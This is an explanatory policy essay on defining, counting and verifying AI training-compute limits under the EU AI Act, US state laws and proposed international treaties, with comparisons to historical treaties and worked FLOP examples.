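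The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 replaced this with distances. Every coastal state gets a shelf of 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), unless a neighbour's claim overlaps. Where the natural shelf and the slope beyond it continue further, the state can choose between two ways of drawing the outer edge:

- 60 nautical miles beyond the foot of the slope
- the furthest point where the sediment is at least 1 percent as thick as the distance back to the foot of the slope, so that a point 150 kilometres out needs 1.5 kilometres of sediment

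Under either method, the shelf can extend no farther than 350 nautical miles from the coast or 100 nautical miles past the line where the water is 2,500 metres deep, whichever is farther.

The 200-mile rule is easy to check but doesn't closely follow the geology. Off Chile, the seabed drops into a deep trench well within that distance, yet Chile still has a legal shelf of 200 miles. Beyond 200 miles, the definition follows the seabed more closely but is much harder to apply. A state has to send survey ships to measure the sediment, then submit the data to a commission of 21 specialists. The specialists can still disagree about where the foot of the slope is, because the convention places it where the gradient changes most only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". Some states have waited more than ten years for the commission's answer.

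## Defining a compute limit: what is counted and how accurately

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose AI model once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can calculate that total fairly reliably once it knows which operations count, but different defensible counting rules can give totals for the same model that differ by a factor of almost ten.

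### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to estimate training compute from either the model's design or the machines that trained it.

The design method uses the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words it reads in training. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how the parameters should change. So, approximately,

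training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold.

Both inputs, parameters and tokens, need a definition. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. The Commission counts every pass, about 10 trillion tokens in all, and gets 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting the text only once would give less than 10²¹. The number of parameters is also ambiguous, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 10¹² parameters but uses 10¹¹ for any one token, the formula gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP using all the parameters and 9 × 10²⁴ using only the active ones. The smaller figure is closer to the amount of computation the chips perform.

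The machine method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100 percent because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If 10,000 of them run for 2.275 million seconds (about 26 days) at 40 percent utilisation, they perform 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as in the design example.

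Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to know, though a developer can take it from its own logs. At 45 percent utilisation, the same run comes to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP and crosses the threshold. The Commission had to assume a value of 50 percent when it estimated the compute behind a small language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours. It got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but 35 percent would have given about 4.6 × 10²³.

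The two methods can also give different results when both are done correctly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission does not count this repeated work, so a developer using the machine method has to subtract it.

### Choices that move the total

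There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. Estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns from a large general collection of data, although developers now do a good deal of work before and after it.

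Suppose the developer in the example then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This takes another 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose also that some of the training text was synthetic. A larger model with 3 × 10¹¹ parameters generated 1.5 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept only the best tenth. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all of them took another 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Together these add a fifth to the pre-training run and bring the total to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

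That is the total under the Commission's rules. The table shows what it would be if the Commission had decided one point the other way. In the table's example, the larger model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the developer abandoned an earlier run after 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and all the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers.

| Choice | Commission's rule | Total under the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and other later training | Counts | 9.9 × 10²⁴ (under) |
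| Synthetic text that the developer discarded | Counts | 9.99 × 10²⁴ (under) |
| Training of the larger model | Does not count | 5.1 × 10²⁵ (over) |
| Abandoned run | Does not count | 1.28 × 10²⁵ (over) |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts in full | 5.4 × 10²⁴ (under), if 8-bit operations count half |

The Commission counts discarded synthetic text because the developer had to generate all of it to find the best tenth. But it does not count failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer throws away the results. A developer with a bad batch of text could plausibly describe it as either discarded text or a failed experiment. Publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public text. The developer in the example could apparently bring its total back down to 9.9 × 10²⁴ by publishing its synthetic text.

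The biggest omission is the training of the larger model. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's output and acquires some of the ability the large model gained in training. There are practical reasons to leave that training out. The small model's developer may not know how much compute the large one took, and in this example the large model is also over the threshold, so its developer already has the extra duties. Even so, a treaty that copied this rule would let a developer use a model well over the limit to build one under it.

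An abandoned training run counts if the developer starts the new model from its trained parameters, but not if all that survives is what the engineers learned. The same principle covers merged models, so merging two models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each produces one of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission does not explain how to count merged models that share an ancestor. If two variants of a 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model each receive another 10²⁴ FLOP of training before they are merged, the total is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the ancestor counted once and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with it counted twice. Counting it once seems right because that computation was done only once, but a treaty should specify the rule.

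How to count operations at different levels of number precision is closer to a pure convention. Chips such as the H100 perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally, while American export rules for chips weight speed by the number of bits. Neither rule is wrong, but the parties to an agreement need to use the same one. The negotiators at Zaragoza stipulated 17.5 leagues to a degree, and this worked well because both sides used it.

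The Commission also had to decide when one model ends and another begins. It considers a model to begin with the large pre-training run, and it treats everything the developer does to the model afterwards, even after release, as part of the same model. Otherwise a developer could restart the compute count by giving the model a new version number.

The loose wording of the 1494 treaty shifted the demarcation line by three or four degrees, while measurement errors often exceeded ten. In the example, the wording matters more than measurement error. The choice of counting rule moves the total from 5.4 × 10²⁴ to 5.1 × 10²⁵, while the Commission expects developers to estimate the total to within 30 percent. This puts drafters in a much better position, because negotiators can fix loose wording themselves.

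However, they cannot repair it permanently. The Commission considers it impossible to list everything that counts, because training methods change too fast. Instead, it gives a general rule, with examples, that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Parties to a treaty would also need somebody to rule on new techniques. The experts at Badajoz had nobody to settle their disputes, and they reached no agreement.

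### What an error margin does to the verdict

The 30 percent margin applies to the figure a developer reports, and the developer uses its own "best judgement" to decide whether the figure is accurate to within that margin. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true total could be above or below the threshold.

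A drafter has to decide how to treat such cases, and the table compares three rules for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the cautious rule, a developer complies only if the whole range is below the limit. Under the lenient rule, a developer is in breach only if the whole range is above it.

| Reported figure | Range at 30 percent | Judged by the figure itself | Cautious rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
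| 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ to 9.8 × 10²⁴ | Under | Under | Under |
| 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ | Under | Over | Under |
| 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.40 × 10²⁵ | Over | Over | Under |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ to 1.95 × 10²⁵ | Over | Over | Over |

The Commission judges by the compute figure itself. Developers must estimate this figure before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate reaches the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it does not, they must keep monitoring their compute use in case the total reaches the threshold later.

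This resembles the factor of 1.3 that American officials wanted for nuclear tests, but that factor had a stated probability of 95 percent, and the Commission gives none. The errors also arise differently. A seismologist measuring someone else's explosion could not control how the rock absorbed the waves, whereas a developer makes its own estimate, knows where the threshold is, and can choose low values for whatever it is unsure of. With enough low choices, a limit of 10²⁵ becomes a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁵ in practice. The Commission requires developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, which should discourage the worst underestimates.

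The margin is wide mainly because the estimate is made before training. Once a run is over, the developer has records of how many chips ran, for how long and how heavily they were used. Negotiators could ask for a rough forecast before training and a much more accurate count afterwards. They could also be stricter about accidental breaches than the nuclear negotiators were, because a developer can stop a training run when the count reaches the limit, while a bomb's designers cannot stop an explosion at 150 kilotons.

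Using 30 percent more compute to train a model makes it little more dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research finding that the compute used for notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, and at that rate 30 percent is about two months' growth. An error of that size matters because of the consequences of being found over the threshold. In the EU, a developer over the threshold has to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, though it can argue that its model should be exempt. Under a treaty that banned larger runs, the same small overshoot could lead one government to accuse another of cheating.

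### The thresholds in force

The EU's figure may not stay at 10²⁵. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and France and Germany have pushed for a higher number to spare local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months but reported that, as of April, the Commission had still not committed to a change. Prighter's online edition of the Act still gives 10²⁵ (*Chapter 5*).

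The EU postponed several parts of the AI Act in 2026, but the rules for general-purpose models continued to apply as planned, according to the National Law Review. The Commission has been able to fine developers under those rules since 2 August.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025. The model in the example is far below this threshold under the Commission's counting rules. California counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot lower its count by switching to whole-number arithmetic. It also counts operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes after the original run.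 But its definition has no rule for synthetic data and no margin of error.

The bill that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This test doesn't require adding the larger model's operations to the smaller one's, but it does require agreement on the price of compute.

Further training by a different company needs its own rule, and lawmakers have tried both a fixed number and a proportion. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a new one. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission gives a company that modifies someone else's model a developer's duties if the modification uses more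 than a third of the original training compute. The two rules nearly coincide for an original model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but for one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the European limit is only 3 × 10²⁴.

### Limits in treaty proposals

No international agreement limits training compute yet, but several groups have proposed one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the numbers from four recent proposals: a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), includes an older treaty draft by Tolga Bilge.

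| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for later training | 10²², monitoring | Monitoring from 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²³, joint international laboratory only | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licence | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
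| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, licence | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

One entry is doubtful. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists the 10²⁵ figure from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a ban, but the earlier paper gives it as an example of a ceiling that would "trigger higher scrutiny".

The proposed thresholds for a ban span a factor of a thousand, far more than the choice of counting rule can change a model's count. Scher and colleagues would forbid the model in the example, Miotti and Aguirre would license it, and Bilge would allow it only in a joint international laboratory. Some of these writers have also proposed very different numbers elsewhere. Bilge co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which starts the ban at 40 times the level in his own draft. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, which Scholefield and colleagues list as the lowest of the early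 proposals. This spread suggests that nobody has a firm basis for saying where the danger begins.

A limit on speed is simpler to define than a limit on total compute. The parties can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, without knowing the utilisation or what happened to the synthetic data. The result still depends on the numerical precision at which speed is measured. About 10,000 H100 chips reach 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, but only about 5,000 are needed at 8-bit. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying a number of chips.

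The limits on speed and total compute also interact. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster with a peak speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. In the proposal by Miotti and colleagues, the speed limit would therefore stop most developers long before the ban on total compute did. Under Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same run would take about nine and a half months, so both limits would constrain developers.

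Most of these differences concern the level of the limit, but an agreement on the level could still fail because the counting rules are unsettled. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or to include later training and even the compute a model uses in operation. According to *The role of compute thresholds*, the total compute used to run a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. If two governments signed a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP without agreeing on what to count, each could sincerely believe that the other had broken it.

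### What the developer knows

In 1494, neither crown could determine its own longitude, even in good faith. A developer that trains a model from scratch on its own machines, however, knows roughly how much compute it will use before it begins, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. It can get the remaining information from its logs, so it can measure its training compute once the parties have written the counting rules.

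A company that builds on a model it downloaded may have no record of how much compute the original took. Slaughter and May note that the Commission has fallback figures for companies that cannot be expected to know or estimate this amount. A company may also not know how much compute went into synthetic text that it bought from a supplier or distilled from a rival's model. As more developers build on one another's work, fewer will be able to give a complete total from their own records.

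The closest parallel with Tordesillas is that parties can choose a definition late, as both crowns did with the starting island. A developer with a model at 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have just as good a reason to argue that discarded text should not count. Negotiators can prevent this by agreeing on the rules, with worked examples, before anyone knows whose model will be near the limit.

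## Checking a compute limit in another country

A developer can count its own training compute, but a rival government has little reason to trust the figure. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of checking it into watching the facilities a country declares, tracking new chips so that they go only to those facilities, and finding undeclared facilities. The eight earlier proposals they compared concentrate on watching declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared facilities to fail first as compute limits get lower.

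AI companies have begun to ask for such checks. On 28 July 2026, leading figures at the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds some of these tools. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals (Fortune, 2026), so the companies want proof that everyone is slowing down.

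### Watching known facilities

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a basic method called compute accounting. The operator records what each chip did and for how long. Inspectors check the records, then work out whether the chip time left over would be enough for a forbidden run. Scher is also the lead author of the draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

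A lower limit requires more complete records. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors could rule out such a run only by accounting for more than 99 percent of them. They would have to account for 92 percent under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and only 21 percent under a limit of 10²⁶. Koopmanschap and Barten think a falling limit does little harm here, because inspectors can watch each chip separately and, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole site. That is true if the site is shut down, but if it keeps running, a lower limit leaves inspectors less room for error.

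Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and described six largely independent layers of checks, from features inside chips to whistleblowers. The table combines their assessment with Scher and Thiergart's and with trials from 2026.

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and a chip register | How many chips a site has, and that they stay there | Feasible now, if the host country gives access |
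| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work | Violations of any kind | Feasible now, but of unknown reliability |
| Current sensor on one chip | Whether that chip is training a model | Laboratory trials |
| Power meter for a whole site | Whether the site is training a model | Simulation |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the operator's records are true | Pilot on one rack of chips |
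| Recording network traffic | What data enters and leaves | Detailed design |
| Slow outside connections | That a group of chips cannot join a larger run | Proposal using existing equipment |
| Security features inside chips | Where a chip is and what it ran | Basic versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |

Inspections need no new technology, but the difficulty is getting a government to let inspectors in. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, check that a random sample of the registered chips is there, and install cameras.

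Power measurements can show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single H200, a successor to Nvidia's H100 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not used to develop it.

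*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. On one H200 chip, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. The model in the trial was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

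To calibrate the monitor, inspectors have to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. If they miss some of it, the alarm sounds constantly, so they know something is wrong. A corrupt recording is harder to notice because it can cause the monitor to miss training. An error in the calibration affects every later reading, as with the seismic correction for Semipalatinsk. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking whether the alarm sounds.

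A meter on the cable that feeds a whole data centre would be easier to install. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide. It gave false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations, or about three a day per site. But the data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

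These sensors detect training but don't count operations. A legal run in progress looks the same as one that will eventually exceed the limit, so inspectors still need the operator's records.

Inspectors can test the records by repeating some of the work. In the version that *OVIG* (2026) describes, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and notes which data it used between them. Inspectors pick a few stretches, rerun the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and see whether they arrive at the next one. They need to repeat only a small part of the work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding a false record if an operator falsifies one in 1,000, however many records there are. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would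 take 0.8 percent of the year at the 10,000-chip site. If every record covers the same amount of chip time, falsifying the records of that run would mean falsifying 0.8 percent of the total, and about 400 random checks would have the same chance of finding a false one.

Repeating a computation is harder than choosing which one to repeat. Large AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice, and Baker and colleagues list testing for fabricated code and data as an unsolved problem. Inspectors also need a data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Amodo is building a pilot system on one rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. The team's independence matters because the field is small. Amodo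 hosted the chip in Kimpson's trial, and Baker and Kulp each helped write both the 2025 overview and one of the power studies.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But at the rate above, one group would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. It would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵, so the restriction works much better for the higher limit.

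Monitoring could also be built into the chips themselves. Some chips, including the H100, already contain a secret key for signing messages and can run programs in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read. Scher and Thiergart doubted that these features would withstand a determined state, and estimated in late 2024 that secure replacements were at least two years away. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed the hardware designs as work to be done.

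### Tracking new chips

Few companies can supply what an advanced AI chip requires. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes beside them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the newest AI chips. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre, which is much easier than searching a continent for data centres.

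China is trying to build its own supply chain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough memory. Epoch expects the shortage to ease by 2030, although Huawei's chips would still be three or four years behind. The supply chain should therefore stay concentrated through the first years of a treaty. Inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories, because a register that each government kept for itself could not be verified. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

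The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI elsewhere treats 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of the total. This unit counts each chip by its performance relative to Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.

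Epoch AI estimates who owns chips from sales revenue, company statements and analysts' estimates, but it does not track which country the chips are in. Its separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips with no known owner, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an accounting error that had inflated its "other" category by about a million chips.

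Smuggling suggests how poorly governments track chips now. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. One percent of that median could perform 10²⁴ operations in four and a half days. In September, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. China does not enforce the US restrictions, so a treaty with its cooperation could track chips better.

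One remedy is to have chips confirm their location. A server sends a message, the chip signs it with its secret key and replies, and the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since networks are often congested, and the method works only while the key stays secret.

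CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a study published by a Georgetown University research centre in September 2026, recommends this method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. The study is about American export controls, where a check is useful if it generates leads, but a treaty would need more certainty.

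A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check for chips, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November. In March the US semiconductor trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do such a check, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Both sides have an interest in the answer they give, so a public trial would be better evidence than either side's claim.

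### Finding undeclared sites

If chips were reliably tracked from the factory, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. Their best tool would be satellite images, because large data centres need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building looks unusual from above. Smaller sites would be harder to spot. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents typically has air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container.

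Electricity records also reveal large sites more easily than small ones. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, although the load could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A site with about 100 chips draws only 0.1 megawatts, which makes it hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary business customers. The records belong to power companies in the country under inspection, and those companies would have to hand them over.

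Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above 10 megawatts are mostly detectable and that detection gets much worse below that. The evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. With only four small sites, the true detection rate for such sites could be as high as about 50 percent, and the study included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Finding every large site also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the software would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

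Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of this. They note that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones. Deliberate concealment makes sites harder to detect, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Outsiders can also estimate the size of a large foreign site once they know about it. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

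### Limits below the detection line

Even a small site can perform a large number of operations given enough time. The table shows how long different numbers of H100 chips would take to reach four possible limits if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
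| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

A site just below the satellite detection threshold of 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If training runs last no more than a year, satellites could therefore help enforce a limit somewhat above 10²⁶ FLOP, but a site too small to detect could break any lower limit. The lowest proposed ban is set at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with only 100 chips could reach in less than ten months.

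A treaty could define a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP exactly, and an honest developer could measure its compute and stay below it. Unlike the Spanish and Portuguese crowns in 1494, both sides would know where the line was. But governments would have no reliable way to find a small site in another country that exceeded the limit, so neither side could be sure that the other was complying.

Checking a low limit would require tracking chips, and the draft by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at 16 H100s. But 16 is a tiny fraction of the roughly one million chips that may have no known owner. While those chips remained in use, checking compliance with the low limit would depend partly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and small sites have fewer staff who might report a violation.

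### What inspectors would learn

Anyone who can see everything a data centre computes can also steal the AI models trained there. A finished model is a file, and a copy gives a rival the result of the whole training run. Governments would also worry about the theft of military work. Baker and colleagues add that monitoring could concentrate information and power in whoever runs it. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and monitoring only the use of thousands of chips over several months.

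Limiting inspections to large-scale computing protects smaller users, but it prevents inspectors from enforcing a low limit. Two thousand chips running for three months perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If inspectors ignored any smaller computation, they could enforce a limit of 10²⁵ operations, but not one of 10²⁴.

The objection applies more to some checks than to others. An inspector who counts chips and reads a power meter learns how much computing a site can do and roughly when it is busy, but very little about the model. Checking what the chips computed could expose more serious secrets. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a few narrow claims, such as that certain chips are used only to answer users and not for training, and reveal only what is needed to verify them.

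Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway device for this purpose. It would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a hash of whatever passed through. A hash is a short code that changes if the data is altered but cannot be used to reconstruct it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. If inspectors challenged a hash, the operator would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them.

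The design also protects the operator from the inspectors. An optical splitter copies everything on the line that carries the hashes, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for several months, plus a modest sum for parts.

No one has yet built this system, which is meant to stop an operator from sending the results of undeclared work out through the cables. It would not prevent the work itself, and the building would still need guarding. The secure facility also raises again the problem of finding a computer that both governments trust.

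Other designs keep the checking inside the operator's own machines. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that repeats selected pieces of training in a processor's sealed area, so a customer can check the work without seeing a proprietary model. That may be enough between a company and its customers, but *OVIG* notes that sealed hardware is still vulnerable to some attacks, and a rival state would have the means to attempt them. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that a computation was correct while revealing nothing else about it, but for large models they still require too much computation for routine use.

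The secrecy objection is strong at present because the checks that protect secrets best are the least ready. Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to admit inspectors, as the American and Soviet governments did at their test sites in 1988, and negotiate which rooms and records the inspectors could see.

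## Keeping a compute limit tied to the danger

Nobody in 1494 could find the demarcation line, but its position was fixed, so it still had the same land on each side when astronomers learned to measure longitude more than two centuries later. Developers can measure training compute fairly well, but the amount needed to train a dangerous kind of model can change. If a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP rules out that kind of model today, developers may still be able to train one in three years without exceeding the limit.

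### Why the same number comes to permit more

Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations a developer needs. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web text, but they now select it carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do.

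Distilling a larger model can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation requires a larger model that has already been trained, so it helps developers catch up more than it helps them get ahead.

Developers can also spend more compute on inference, or running a finished model. A model may do better if it reasons at length, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model working this way might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training to reach an ability that would take 10²⁶ in a model that answers at once. It also finds that existing compute thresholds all leave out inference.

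Counting inference towards the training total would hardly help. A model with 10¹¹ parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Making 10,000 attempts at one problem, at a million tokens each, would use 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.02 percent of a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute could make a model below a compute threshold as capable as models above it. But Ord doubts that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute without much more research.

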